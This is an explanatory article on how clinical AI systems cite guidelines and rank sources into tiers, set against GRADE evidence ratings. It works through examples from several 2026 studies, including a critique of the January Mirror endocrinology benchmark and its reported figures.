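# Source tiers and citations in clinical AI answers: whether guideline grounding shows that a system is reliable

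## Guidelines, evidence grades and citations in medical AI answers

A clinical guideline is a document in which a medical society or public body recommends how to diagnose or treat a condition. Doctors read guidelines directly, and increasingly they also see them cited in AI answers to medical questions. The makers of these AI systems often report how many answers cite a guideline. How informative that figure is depends on how guideline panels reach their recommendations and, separately, on how the citations get into the answers.

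OpenEvidence, an American platform that searches a curated body of medical literature and writes answers with references, is the best documented of these systems. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026) reports that the platform's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The underlying paper, in the medical journal *JAMA*, covered 270 million queries from 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners over that period. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article on iamedicale.org, reports that 33.1% of the queries concerned treatment and 13.9% diagnosis, and that three of the study's authors work for the company. Truveta's *650,000 American physicians. One AI tool* (2026), relaying NBC News in May, gives the company's own count as about 650,000 physicians, nearly two-thirds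 of those in the country. The *JAMA* figure of 703,265 also includes nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so the company was probably counting active users more loosely.

Use of AI for this purpose is growing beyond one product. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 39% of US physicians reported using AI for summaries of research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. Access is also getting easier. On 3 December 2026, OpenEvidence announced that any US hospital can connect the platform to its electronic health records for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*).

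### From trials to guidelines

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to one treatment or another by chance and compare what happens to them. One trial seldom settles a question, because it may be small, researchers may have lost track of many patients, or the patients may have been healthier than those in an ordinary clinic. Researchers therefore bring trials together in a systematic review. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) defines a systematic review as an investigation of one specific question that uses explicit, preplanned methods to find, select, assess and summarise the relevant studies.

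A review of treatments estimates their effects, such as how many fewer strokes and how many more serious bleeds to expect per thousand patients. A guideline panel uses the review to decide what doctors should do, which also requires judgements that no trial can supply. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* gives the example of new blood thinners for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Before recommending anything, the panel must agree on which outcomes to consider and which evidence to include. It must also weigh strokes avoided against bleeds caused, and patients differ about how to weigh them.

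A guideline is a judgement made from evidence. The Institute of Medicine committee defined guidelines as "statements that include recommendations intended to optimize patient care", informed by a systematic review and an assessment of benefits and harms. Two competent panels can start from the same studies and give different advice. The committee complained of a glut of conflicting recommendations from different organisations and set conditions for calling a guideline trustworthy. The panel should include several disciplines and representatives of the people affected, work openly, and limit conflicts of interest. It should rate the quality of the evidence and the strength of each recommendation, and revise the guideline when important new evidence appears.

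### Certainty of evidence and strength of recommendation

More than a hundred organisations, including the World Health Organization, produce those two ratings with the GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation).

Certainty of evidence is how confident one can be in the research behind a claim. A more exact version comes from Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*: it is confidence that the true effect of a treatment lies on one side of a threshold, or within a particular range. There are four levels, high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers record what happened without assigning the treatment, starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if they find serious problems of five kinds:

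- flaws in how the researchers ran the studies (risk of bias)
- results that disagree without explanation (inconsistency)
- patients, treatments or outcomes unlike those in the question (indirectness)
- too little data for a firm estimate (imprecision)
- signs that unfavourable studies never reached print (publication bias)

Occasionally they raise a rating, mainly when an effect is so large that bias could hardly explain it, as with insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis.

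An example from Guyatt and colleagues shows that the same trials can lead to different certainty ratings, depending on the claim. Pooled trials of corticosteroids for community-acquired pneumonia found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If reviewers ask whether the drugs prevent any deaths, they leave the rating unchanged because the whole interval shows a benefit. If they decide that patients would consider a reduction of fewer than 10 deaths per 1,000 unimportant, and so ask whether the drugs prevent at least 10, they lower the rating because the interval includes smaller reductions. If they set the threshold at 5, they again leave the rating unchanged. Because each rating applies to a claim about an outcome, one document can contain claims at all four levels of certainty.

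Strength of recommendation is how firmly a panel advises an action. Under *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a panel makes a strong recommendation when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and a conditional (or weak) one when the balance is less clear. Panels usually word strong recommendations as "we recommend" and conditional ones as "we suggest". In choosing between them, panels weigh the certainty of the evidence, the size of the benefits, harms and burdens, and the values of the patients affected. They consider cost, feasibility and fairness mainly when advising on a whole population.

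The certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation do not always match. If excellent trials establish that a drug prevents a few strokes and causes about as many serious bleeds, the certainty is high, but the recommendation should still be conditional because sensible patients will make different choices. Guyatt allows a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence only in special circumstances, a limit that panels do not always respect. Evidence of benefit and evidence of harm may also differ in certainty. Doctors long gave corticosteroids for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, even though the evidence of benefit had never been better than low certainty and the evidence of harm was high certainty.

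An AI answer that reads "guidelines recommend drug A" loses all of this information unless the system also shows the ratings. OpenEvidence has added related ratings. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*, reported in July that the platform now uses the GRADE framework to evaluate and display the quality of medical literature. GRADE rates the whole body of evidence on an outcome, not single documents, so a grade attached to one source is closer to a source tier, which ranks a source by its type or quality.

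### How an answer gets its citations

A language model can name a source without opening it. Training on a large body of text gives the model parametric memory, which is whatever it can state without looking anything up. The name comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When asked for a source, the model can use this memory to generate authors, a title and a year that look like a real reference, but sometimes no matching paper exists.

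In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches for relevant passages before the model writes an answer. It turns the question into a query, ranks passages from an index of papers, guidelines or drug information, and adds the top few to the model's input with the question. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on generating text with evidence attached. Among the methods that draw on outside documents, 58% retrieve before writing. The survey also notes that plain RAG produces no references, so a designer has to add them, for instance by instructing the model to end each sentence with the number of the passage it came from.

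Retrieval also doesn't stop a model from drawing on what it learned in training. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, gave two models from 2024 the 16 top-ranked passages for each of 200 medical questions and traced every reference in the answers. They found that 11.1% of GPT-4o's references, and 34.5% of those from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, matched none of the retrieved passages. The models had supplied these references themselves, but a reader would reasonably have assumed that the answers came from the search results.

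In the third route, the system finishes a draft and then looks for sources that match it. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared this with citing while writing. Human checkers found every claim adequately backed by its cited source in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards, and in 69% of those with citations added during writing. The experiments used a small model almost throughout, and none of the four test sets was specifically clinical, so the exact figures may not carry over to a medical product. The higher score for citing afterwards is not surprising, though, since a second pass devoted to finding matching sources ought to be good at it.

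A source added in the second pass cannot influence the answer unless that pass also rewrites the draft. Writing an answer from memory and then attaching a source that appears to fit is called post-rationalisation. It can also happen under RAG, when the model would have given the same answer anyway and merely picks out a retrieved passage that agrees. In both cases, the reader sees the same numbered citation at the end of a sentence.

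### Five questions to ask of a citation

The editorial published with the *JAMA* study warned that a citation is not a validation. According to the iamedicale.org article *OpenEvidence*, the editorial cautioned that a reference does not guarantee that the source was read correctly or applied correctly to the patient. A citation can mislead a reader in at least three other ways.

| Question | Term | What a checker needs |
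|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Existence | A library database |
| Does it support the statement? | Citation support | The text of the source |
| Did it shape the answer? | Causal use | The system, to run again with a different source |
| Does it apply to this patient? | Applicability | The patient's details and the full recommendation |
| Is the source itself sound? | Soundness | The methods and evidence behind the source |

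In a hypothetical case, a doctor asks what dose of corvaxaban, an imaginary blood thinner, to give an 81-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and poor kidney function. The system answers "10 mg twice daily" and cites a 2023 guideline from a national heart society.

Perhaps the society published no guideline in 2023, and the model made up a plausible title. A library database search would quickly expose this, and the better systems seem to have largely stopped inventing references. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined 4,979 references from the platform and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the references supported the clinical claims.

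Now suppose the guideline is real, but it mentions 10 mg twice daily in a chapter on blood clots in the leg and gives no dose for atrial fibrillation. The citation then doesn't support the answer, even though the source exists. Broadly similar errors occur in practice. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven early evaluations, lists misinterpretation despite accurate citations among the platform's limitations.

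Suppose next that the guideline does give 10 mg for atrial fibrillation, but the model learned the figure in training and the system attached the guideline afterwards. Checking the page would confirm the dose but not reveal where the model got it. To test this, someone could swap in an altered copy of the guideline that gives 5 mg and ask again. If the answer is still 10 mg, the system did not use the document to produce the dose. The dose may be right today, but if the society lowers it next year, the system could keep answering 10 mg, possibly citing the new edition. A citation can therefore be good evidence for a statement without showing that the system that produced it is reliable.

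Causal use does not protect this patient either. Suppose the model takes its 10 mg dose from the retrieved page, where the panel recommends it for adults with normal kidney function. Two paragraphs later, in a passage that the search did not return, the panel halves the dose for patients with kidneys like hers. The system would then quote the guideline accurately but give her the wrong dose. The label "strong" would not have helped. *A guide for health professionals to interpret and use recommendations in guidelines* explains that strong recommendations should suit all or almost all patients. That means the patients the panel had in mind, and the Institute of Medicine committee noted that many guidelines leave out a significant number of people, including those with several illnesses.

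Finally, the guideline might have a recommendation for exactly such patients that also gives 10 mg. The panel may have based it on one small observational study, rated the certainty very low and written "we suggest". Or the manufacturer may have paid two of the panel's members, or a large trial may since have found too many bleeds at that dose. In each case the reference is real, supports the statement, determined the answer and covers the woman in the clinic, but her doctor still has little reason to trust the dose.

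## How sources are sorted into tiers

A source tier could help the doctor in the last example if it showed that a recommendation was weak even though it came from a genuine guideline. Most tiers can't show this because they are based on something other than the strength of the evidence, such as the type of document or the number of sources that agree.

### Ranking by document type

January Mirror, an endocrinology system from the company January AI, ranks whole documents by type. *Benchmarking an Evidence-Grounded Clinical Intelligence Layer on the ESAP 2025 Endocrinology Examination* (Hosseinian, Shahneh and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers. The first is guidelines and practice statements from bodies such as the Endocrine Society and the American Diabetes Association. The second is "high-impact" peer-reviewed literature from journals with a reputation for sound methods. The third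 is landmark and pivotal randomised trials. Pivotal trials are the late-stage trials on which regulators base their approval of a drug.

Sorting sources by type is easy and repeatable. A librarian or a simple program can usually do it from the title page, and the result doesn't change with the question. It also makes some medical sense, because a good guideline panel has already weighed the trials that a doctor would otherwise have to read.

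One guideline can contain claims at all four levels of certainty. Hosseinian and colleagues describe their collection as having "explicit tiering by evidence strength", but a corvaxaban recommendation that rests on one small observational study would be in the same top tier as one backed by ten large trials.

Even a source's type is not always clear. Mirror's examples of top-tier sources include a 2023 consensus statement on type 2 diabetes from the American Association of Clinical Endocrinology. A consensus statement records what a group of experts agree on, and they may not have done the systematic review that the Institute of Medicine expects a guideline to be based on.

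Mirror puts trials in the bottom tier, which looks odd because GRADE starts evidence from randomised trials at high certainty. Hosseinian and colleagues don't explain this choice. One possible defence is that the middle tier probably includes systematic reviews, and a review of ten trials deserves more weight than any one of them. Pivotal trials also tend to compare a new drug with a placebo in carefully selected patients, so they often don't show which of several drugs a doctor should try first.

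The makers define the middle tier by journal rather than by study design, so it can include observational studies and narrative reviews, which summarise a field without a systematic search. A large trial will often be better evidence than either. The tiers also overlap, because many pivotal trials of diabetes and obesity drugs appeared in the kind of journal that the middle tier covers. The makers report the highest tier cited in each answer, which treats the tiers as a ranking, although they may have meant only to list the parts of their collection and added the trials to cover newer drugs.

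*ClinicBot* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) describes a chatbot that uses a single document, the American Diabetes Association's 2025 Standards of Care, to answer questions. The chatbot sorts the document's contents into tiers, with formal recommendations first, then tables of diagnostic criteria, then narrative text. The lowest tier therefore includes guidance for particular populations, where a guideline panel might explain that the usual dose doesn't suit people with poor kidney function.

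### Keeping the ratings separate

A designer can keep the simplicity of document types and still preserve the panel's own ratings, by storing them in separate fields. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, did this for Med Evidence Bench, a set of test questions for medical models. They drew on about 40,000 documents in three tiers:

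- A: current national or international evidence-based guidelines, and regulators' safety documents
- B: peer-reviewed consensus statements
- C: current authoritative textbooks, and operating procedures that an institution has validated

Besides the tier, each record can hold the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation, as the source reported them. The team did not let software infer either from the tier, so the corvaxaban recommendation would appear as tier A, very low certainty, conditional. A record can also hold the target population, the document version and the exact passage, which would help a doctor see whether the advice covers an 81-year-old with poor kidney function.

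This takes a lot of work, because the benchmark has 6,411 scoring criteria and physicians had to confirm a source passage for each one that states a medical claim. The quality of the ratings also depends on the panels that issued them. Some panels publish no ratings, and others use their own scales. The American Diabetes Association, for instance, grades its recommendations with letters. A "B" in one guideline may not mean the same thing as a "moderate" in another.

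Med Evidence Bench has no tier for trials or systematic reviews. This restriction is reasonable for a test, because examiners need settled answers to mark against, but it would be a serious gap in a product for doctors, who often ask about drugs too new for any guideline. Zhao and colleagues caution that their tiering is "not itself a validated grading system".

### Counting agreement

HEG-TKG, a research system for six rare nerve and muscle diseases, assigns tiers to facts instead of documents. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, built it as a knowledge graph, a database in which each link states a fact, such as "Duchenne muscular dystrophy, treated with, corticosteroids". Some links come from curated sources, among them care guidelines and GeneReviews, a collection of expert-written chapters on genetic diseases. Language models extracted the rest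 from the abstracts of research papers. A rule then gives each link a tier and a confidence score:

- Gold (0.95): the fact comes from a curated source, or a model finds it in a paper and a curated source confirms it.
- Silver (0.85): at least two models extract the same fact, or at least two papers support it.
- Bronze (0.70): one model extracts the fact from one paper.

Each tier has a fixed score. A score of 0.95 does not mean that Ahmed and colleagues checked a sample of gold links and found 95% of them correct.

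Agreement is useful evidence when the sources are independent. But a link can become silver because two models extracted it from the same abstract, which shows only that they interpreted the abstract the same way. The rule also doesn't account for study size or design. Two case reports that make the same claim are rated silver, while a trial with 15,000 patients stays at bronze if only one model extracts its result.

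Perhaps for this reason, most links are bronze. Across 36 test cases, the system retrieved 26,139 links, counting repeats, of which 89.2% were bronze, 8.7% silver and 2.2% gold. A doctor who distrusted bronze would have to discard about nine in ten links. In one sample timeline for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the age at which boys lose the ability to walk is rated bronze, although neurologists know this milestone well.

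Ahmed and colleagues also translate the tiers into GRADE terms, with gold as high certainty, silver as moderate and bronze as low. This is a mistake, or could lead to one, because a fact in an expert-written chapter may rest on a handful of observations, which GRADE would rate low or very low. In their supplement, they make the more modest claim that the tiers reflect confidence in how they built the graph. Gold links can also point to irrelevant papers. A neurologist found a paper on myasthenia gravis of the eye tagged gold beside a claim about Guillain-Barré syndrome, a different disease.

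Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, combine agreement with other signals. They extracted facts from Chinese diabetes guidelines with three language models and gave each fact a quality score between 0 and 1:

quality = 0.3 × structure + 0.7 × support

The structure score measures whether the fact is well formed. A drug can treat a disease, for example, but a disease can't treat a drug. The support score has three parts:

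support = 0.3 × model agreement + 0.2 × passage frequency + 0.5 × human check

Facts that score at least 0.85 are "core", those from 0.70 up to 0.85 are "extended", and the rest are "exploratory".

Suppose all three models extract a perfectly formed fact from a single passage, and nobody has reviewed it. Model agreement is 1, passage frequency is about 0.36 on the researchers' logarithmic scale, and the human check is 0.5 because the fact is unreviewed. Support comes to 0.62 and quality to 0.73, which puts the fact in the extended tier. If a reviewer then accepts it, the human check rises to 1, quality rises to 0.91 and the fact moves to the core tier. The reviewer has mainly confirmed that the software copied the guideline correctly, which is useful but doesn't make the evidence from the underlying trials more certain.

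### Grading the evidence itself

EvidenceGrade, the GRADE-based feature that OpenEvidence launched in July 2026, is meant to assess the research behind a claim. In principle, the doctor in the corvaxaban example needs this, but a grade on a single paper can capture only part of what GRADE measures.

A careful reader can judge two of the five reasons for lowering a GRADE rating largely from one paper: flaws in how the researchers ran the study, and too little data for a firm estimate. Judging whether results disagree requires the other studies, and judging publication bias requires looking for signs of unpublished ones. Indirectness depends on the patient. A trial in people with normal kidneys is direct evidence for a healthy 50-year-old but indirect evidence for the 81-year-old woman, so a fixed label on that trial will be wrong for one of them.

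For a full GRADE rating, the system would have to assemble all the relevant studies for each question and rate them together, outcome by outcome, which amounts to a small systematic review. For guidelines, it takes less work to show the panel's own rating next to the recommendation, as Zhao and colleagues do in their records.

Doctors would also need to know how often the automatic grades match those of trained GRADE reviewers who rate the same outcomes, because displaying a grade does not show that it is right.

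### The same sources under four schemes

Suppose each row below is the only material a system holds on whether corvaxaban prevents strokes in atrial fibrillation, and only one model extracts the claim from each paper. The last column gives the certainty a GRADE reviewer might assign to that material alone.

| Material | Mirror | Med Evidence Bench | HEG-TKG | GRADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline recommendation based on one small observational study | Top | A | Gold, if curated | Low or very low |
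| Society consensus statement based on the same study | Top | B | Bronze | Low or very low |
| Systematic review of five large trials | Middle | No tier | Bronze | High, unless problems lower it |
| One large pivotal trial | Bottom, or middle because of its journal | No tier | Bronze | High, unless problems lower it |
| Two case reports | No clear tier | No tier | Silver | Low at best |

The same guideline recommendation gets the best label in three of the schemes and a poor rating under GRADE. The systematic review gets nearly the opposite ratings. HEG-TKG ranks the two case reports above the review because it counts papers, and the review is only one.

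If all five rows were in one collection, HEG-TKG would merge the matching claims into a single gold link, with the case reports listed among its sources. A GRADE reviewer would also consider the material together, but would base the rating mainly on the trials. Med Evidence Bench would still show tier A for the guideline, but readers would at least see a warning about the small study in the separate certainty field.

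### How tiers steer an answer

A tier shown only as a badge next to a finished answer does not change the answer. In the systems above, tiers also influence what the model reads or how it writes.

The simplest method is to rank sources in a fixed order. ClinicBot first assigns the question to a section of the guideline, then collects that section's material, with recommendations first. Nananukul and Kejriwal illustrate this with a man whose fasting blood glucose is 130 mg/dL. The system retrieves a recommendation that defines prediabetes as 100 to 125 mg/dL, then answers that 130 indicates prediabetes. But 130 is above that range, and the association's threshold for diabetes is 126, so the man may well have diabetes. ClinicBot also checks that the numbers it quotes match the guideline, but a system can quote a range correctly and still misjudge whether the patient falls within it.

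In a small test of 30 questions, ClinicBot gave 19 fully correct answers, 10 that were correct but missed minor details, and one that was wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not run a version without the fixed order, so the test can't show how much the order contributed.

Hu and colleagues use a softer method, in which quality competes with relevance:

ranking score = 0.4 × quality + 0.6 × relevance

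For example, a core fact with quality 0.90 and relevance 0.80 would score 0.84 under the formula, and an exploratory fact with quality 0.55 and relevance 1 would score 0.82. The core fact would therefore rank higher, whereas ranking by relevance alone would put the exploratory fact first. The model receives the 15 highest-scoring facts and five passages of guideline text, so it never sees a fact ranked below 15th.

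Tiers can also appear in the prompt, the text that the model receives with the question. Ahmed and colleagues list gold links before silver and bronze ones in most of their searches. They also tell the model to present treatments in tier order and add caveats to bronze claims. A new drug with one large trial could then appear below an older drug with two small studies. In Mirror, several components propose answers and a final stage chooses among them, partly on "evidence quality". The company keeps the ranking rules secret, so outsiders can't check how often a tier decides the answer.

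Hu and colleagues wrote the most detailed prompt. The model should base its answer mainly on core facts, use extended facts as support, and never present an exploratory fact as a definite conclusion. For dosages, contraindications (reasons not to give a treatment) and adverse reactions, the model may use exploratory facts only for reference. If the only source for "corvaxaban 10 mg twice daily" were an exploratory fact, the model should not recommend that dose. It could mention the dose as something to verify, or tell the doctor that the evidence is limited.

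This rule is a sensible precaution because a misread dose can do a lot of harm, but language models do not always follow such instructions. These tiers also mostly measure how reliably the software extracted a fact, so the rule guards against copying errors but not weak research. A correctly copied dose could reach the core tier even if the guideline panel based it on one poor study.

Hu and colleagues tested the two uses of their tiers separately on 301 questions. The share of answers that omitted the required fact altogether fell from 8.3% to 5.0% when the ranking included quality, a difference that chance would not easily explain (p = 0.031). When the tier rules were also added to the prompt, the share of answers that contradicted the guideline evidence fell from 4.7% to 2.7% (from about 14 answers to about 8), which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.180).

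There is some evidence that tiers help a system find the right material, but little evidence so far that they make the model write more carefully. Even the first result needs caution, because the researchers built the questions from facts already in their graph, and one language model both wrote the answers and judged most of them. Two clinicians, who did not know which system had produced each answer, preferred the full system to a model without retrieval, but they did not rate a version without tiers. Better tiers would also have done little to prevent the 16 omissions that remained in the full system, because in 15 of them the required fact was not among the 15 facts that the search passed to the model.

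### How accurate automatic tiers are

Hu and colleagues also compared their automatic scores with expert judgement. The experts marked whether each extracted fact was correct, which is a narrower task than grading the research behind it. In a sample of 300 facts from the guidelines the team used to build the graph, the experts judged about 94% of core facts and 78% of extended facts correct. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the team chose the cut-offs between tiers using the same 300 facts.

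A harder test used the 2024 edition of the Chinese diabetes guideline and two language models that had not been used for the original collection. On 1,888 facts from this edition, the quality score had an AUC of 0.748, meaning that a correct fact would score higher than an incorrect one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In this test, the score was based only on structure and model agreement, because it could not include human checks or passage counts.

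An AUC of 0.748 is useful for ordering search results but is a weak basis for trusting any particular fact. An estimated 47.6% of the facts in the best class for structure were correct. This matters for the finished system because facts from the 2024 edition make up more than half of its graph. A hospital that updated such a system whenever a guideline changed would have the same problem unless people reviewed the new facts.

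Agreement between models and good structure can both miss errors. Of the 859 incorrect facts in the test, 565 were each extracted by only one model, so agreement filters out many mistakes, but all three models extracted 82. In 57 cases the fact was true for some patients, but the software had dropped the condition and stored it as true for everyone. For example, "10 mg twice daily for adults with normal kidney function" would become "10 mg twice daily". Such errors made up about the same share of the mistakes in the best class for structure as in the class below it, presumably because a dose without its condition is still a well-formed fact. If one of these errors reached the core tier, the reference-only rule for dosages would not apply to it.

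## What a guideline citation rate measures

Once someone has decided which sources count as guidelines, a program can count how often a system cites them. The guideline citation rate is the share of answers that cite at least one guideline. The guideline share is the share of all citations that point to guidelines. The two can differ greatly, mainly because some systems cite two or three sources per answer and others cite thirty.

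### Rate and share

Suppose System A gives ten citations with every answer, and one of the ten is a guideline. Its guideline citation rate is 100% and its guideline share is 10%. System B gives one citation per answer, and in six answers out of ten that citation is a guideline, so its rate and share are both 60%. System A has the higher rate, but a doctor who opens one of its citations at random will usually not find a guideline.

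A short formula connects the two figures. Let p be the chance that any one citation is a guideline, and n the number of citations in an answer. The chance that one citation is something else is 1 − p. If the citations are independent of each other, the chance that all n of them are something else is (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one guideline) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In Lotan and colleagues' audit of OpenEvidence, n averaged about 33 references per answer. The platform returned 4,979 references in response to 150 standardised prompts from five specialties. Most were recent and high-impact, and three abstracts had attribution errors. If each reference independently had a 5% chance of being a guideline, about 82% of answers of that length would cite at least one.

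The table gives the rate that the formula predicts for other combinations.

| Guideline share | 3 citations per answer | 10 citations per answer | 33 citations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 28% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 82% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 97% |
| 25% | 58% | 94% | Over 99% |

A system that gives 33 citations per answer, 5% of them to guidelines, would have a higher guideline citation rate than one that gives three citations per answer, 25% of them to guidelines.

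Real citations are not independent. A question about blood pressure targets may bring up several guidelines, while a question about how a hormone works may bring up none. Suppose half of the 150 prompts had no relevant guideline, and guidelines made up 10% of the references for the other half. Guidelines would still make up 5% of all references, but the guideline citation rate would drop from 82% to about 48%.

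Five per cent of 4,979 references is 249. If those 249 guidelines filled the reference lists of as few answers as possible, they would appear in only eight of the 150 answers, a rate of 5%. If a designer made sure that every answer included one, the rate would be 100%. So a reader can't work out the share from the rate without knowing the number of citations per answer and having some idea of how the guidelines cluster. A company can also raise its rate just by making its reference lists longer, without changing any of its advice.

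The guideline share also depends on which citations are counted. *Utility of large language models as information tools for nursing care* compares the sources that two chatbots cited when answering questions about gout. Guidelines made up 11 of ChatGPT's 23 citations (47.8%) and 8 of DeepSeek's 21 (38.1%). DeepSeek had supplied 25 papers, but the researchers left four out of the percentages because they contained false information. Including them would lower DeepSeek's guideline share to 32%. Excluding bad references makes a system's answers look better sourced than they were for the people who read them.

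### The January Mirror study

The most detailed published example of a guideline citation rate comes from January AI. Hosseinian and colleagues tested the company's system, Mirror, on the 120 multiple-choice questions in the 2025 Endocrine Self-Assessment Program, which the Endocrine Society writes for endocrinologists preparing for certification exams. Each question describes a patient and has one best answer.

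In one case, a previously healthy man has abdominal pain and low blood pressure a few days after a COVID-19 vaccine, and a scan shows bleeding into both adrenal glands. The correct answer is intravenous hydrocortisone, because the failing glands are the immediate threat to his life. Mirror chose hydrocortisone. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 identified the rare clotting disorder behind the bleeding but chose to treat that first.

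Mirror answered 105 of the 120 questions correctly, or 87.5% (95% confidence interval 80.4% to 92.3%). GPT-5.2 scored 74.6%, GPT-5 74.0% and Google's Gemini-3-Pro 69.8%. On the 30 questions that people found hardest, Mirror got 23 right and GPT-5.2 got 16. On average, 62.3% of the endocrinologists who took the assessment answered each question correctly, although they may have looked things up. Newer models have since replaced the other three models, so the gap could be different today.

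Mirror could consult only its own closed collection of endocrinology sources. The rival models could search the web without limit and were instructed to prefer society guidelines, journal articles and authoritative references. Hosseinian and colleagues conclude that curated evidence can outperform web search. They also acknowledge that the comparison mixes several differences between the systems, and that their collection may have suited this exam. That seems quite likely, because the Endocrine Society wrote the questions and its guidelines are part of Mirror's top tier. All six authors work for January AI or advise it. The team couldn't release its test materials because the questions are under copyright.

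Mirror cited at least one society guideline in 89 of its 120 answers (74.2%). The study gives no such rate for the rivals, which only had to pick an answer. Without one, it is hard to know whether 74.2% is high for this exam, or whether citing guidelines contributed to Mirror's better score.

A comparison within Mirror's own answers would have been more useful, but Hosseinian and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the 89 answers that cited a guideline and the 31 that didn't. From the totals alone, the answers with a guideline could have been either more or less accurate than those without. If all 15 mistakes were among the 31 answers without a guideline, Mirror was right every time it cited one and only 52% of the time when it didn't. If all 15 were among the 89, it was right 83% of the time when it cited a guideline and every time when it didn't.

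### Checking Mirror's figures

The study also classified answers by the "highest evidence tier" they cited, which was guidelines in 41.7% of answers, peer-reviewed literature in 33.8%, pivotal trials in 20.9% and other sources in 3.6%.

A guideline was the highest-tier source in 41.7% of answers, which doesn't fit with the 74.2% that cited one. If guidelines are the top tier, the two figures should be the same, because every answer that cites a guideline has a guideline as its highest tier. Ranking guidelines below trials and journal articles would remove the contradiction, because 41.7% would then be the answers that cited guidelines and nothing ranked higher. But that would reverse the order in which Hosseinian and colleagues describe their tiers.

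The percentages also don't fit a total of 120 answers. Forty answers would be 33.3% and 41 would be 34.2%, so no whole number of answers gives 33.8%. The same is true of 20.9% and 3.6%, so these are probably not percentages of the 120 answers.

The percentages are most likely shares of citations with the wrong label. In that case, 41.7% is Mirror's guideline share and 74.2% is its guideline citation rate. The formula above would produce that pair of figures with about 2.5 citations per answer, which is plausible for a system like this. The percentages could also describe the different sources that Mirror cited, with each source counted once. The smallest total that gives all four percentages is 139, made up of 58, 47, 29 and 5. That total is too small to be the number of citations, because it would include only 58 guideline citations and the 89 answers that cite guidelines need at least 89.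 It could be the number of separate documents. Both explanations are inferences from the published numbers, and the company has the data to settle the question.

GPT-5.2's score has a smaller mismatch. The breakdown by difficulty implies 91 correct answers, which is 75.8% of 120, whereas the published 74.6% would match 91 out of 122. The difference is too small to change the ranking, but it is another sign that some percentages in the study have a denominator other than 120.

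The study's claim of "100% citation accuracy" comes from a manual check of the citations for 60 randomly chosen questions. A clinical reviewer who had not helped to develop Mirror checked whether the source was in the collection, whether Mirror had quoted or paraphrased the passage accurately, and whether the evidence logically supported the chosen answer. All 60 passed, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 94% to 100%, so the check can't rule out a problem in one answer in thirty.

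The reviewer almost certainly approved citations attached to wrong answers. Mirror got 15 of the 120 questions wrong, so a random sample of 60 answers would include 7.5 wrong ones on average, and the chance of including none is about 1 in 90,000.

A wrong answer can pass the citation check even when the reviewer makes no mistake. In one question that Mirror got wrong, a patient had a large pituitary tumour and raised levels of both prolactin and growth hormone. Mirror chose a dopamine agonist, a type of drug that treats prolactin-producing tumours. The right next step was to confirm acromegaly, the disease that excess growth hormone causes. A guideline that recommends dopamine agonists for prolactin-producing tumours would pass all three parts of the check, because it exists, Mirror could quote it correctly, and it supports giving the drug. The answer would still be wrong for this patient.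 Mirror could therefore have a perfect citation score and still get one question in eight wrong, which is its actual error rate.

Finally, Hosseinian and colleagues report that Mirror's treatment answers agreed with the relevant society guideline on 63 of 73 questions (86.3%). Mirror also answered 63 of these questions correctly, presumably the same 63. If the exam's correct answers follow the guidelines, any answer that agrees with the guideline is also correct, and the concordance figure adds no new evidence. The team attributes the high concordance to Mirror's "systematic prioritization" of authoritative guidance. But GPT-5.2 got 70.8% of the treatment questions right, so by the same reasoning its concordance would be about 71% without any source tiers.

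### Counting organisations instead of guidelines

Other audits report figures that are easy to mistake for a guideline citation rate. In *Authority Signals in Claude AI Health Citations*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) put 3,172 consumer health questions to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in February 2026. Google Research had collected the questions from search-engine suggestions. After exclusions, the audit covered 10,038 citations in answers to 3,075 questions. Of these citations, 97.8% pointed to what the researchers call established institutional sources.

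Hospitals and other medical institutions accounted for 36.5% of the citations, government bodies for 31.6%, and professional associations and advocacy groups for 28.4%. The Mayo Clinic received nearly a quarter of the total, and peer-reviewed journals received 0.4%. The "established" group also includes encyclopaedias and news outlets, but Claude rarely cited either.

The 97.8% is a share of citations, classified by the organisation behind each page. The audit has no category for guidelines, so the American Diabetes Association's Standards of Care and a leaflet from the association about healthy snacks would both count as professional association pages. Claude may have cited few full guidelines, since medical societies publish many of theirs in journals and journals made up a tiny share of the citations. This is weak evidence, because societies and governments also post guidelines on their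 own websites.

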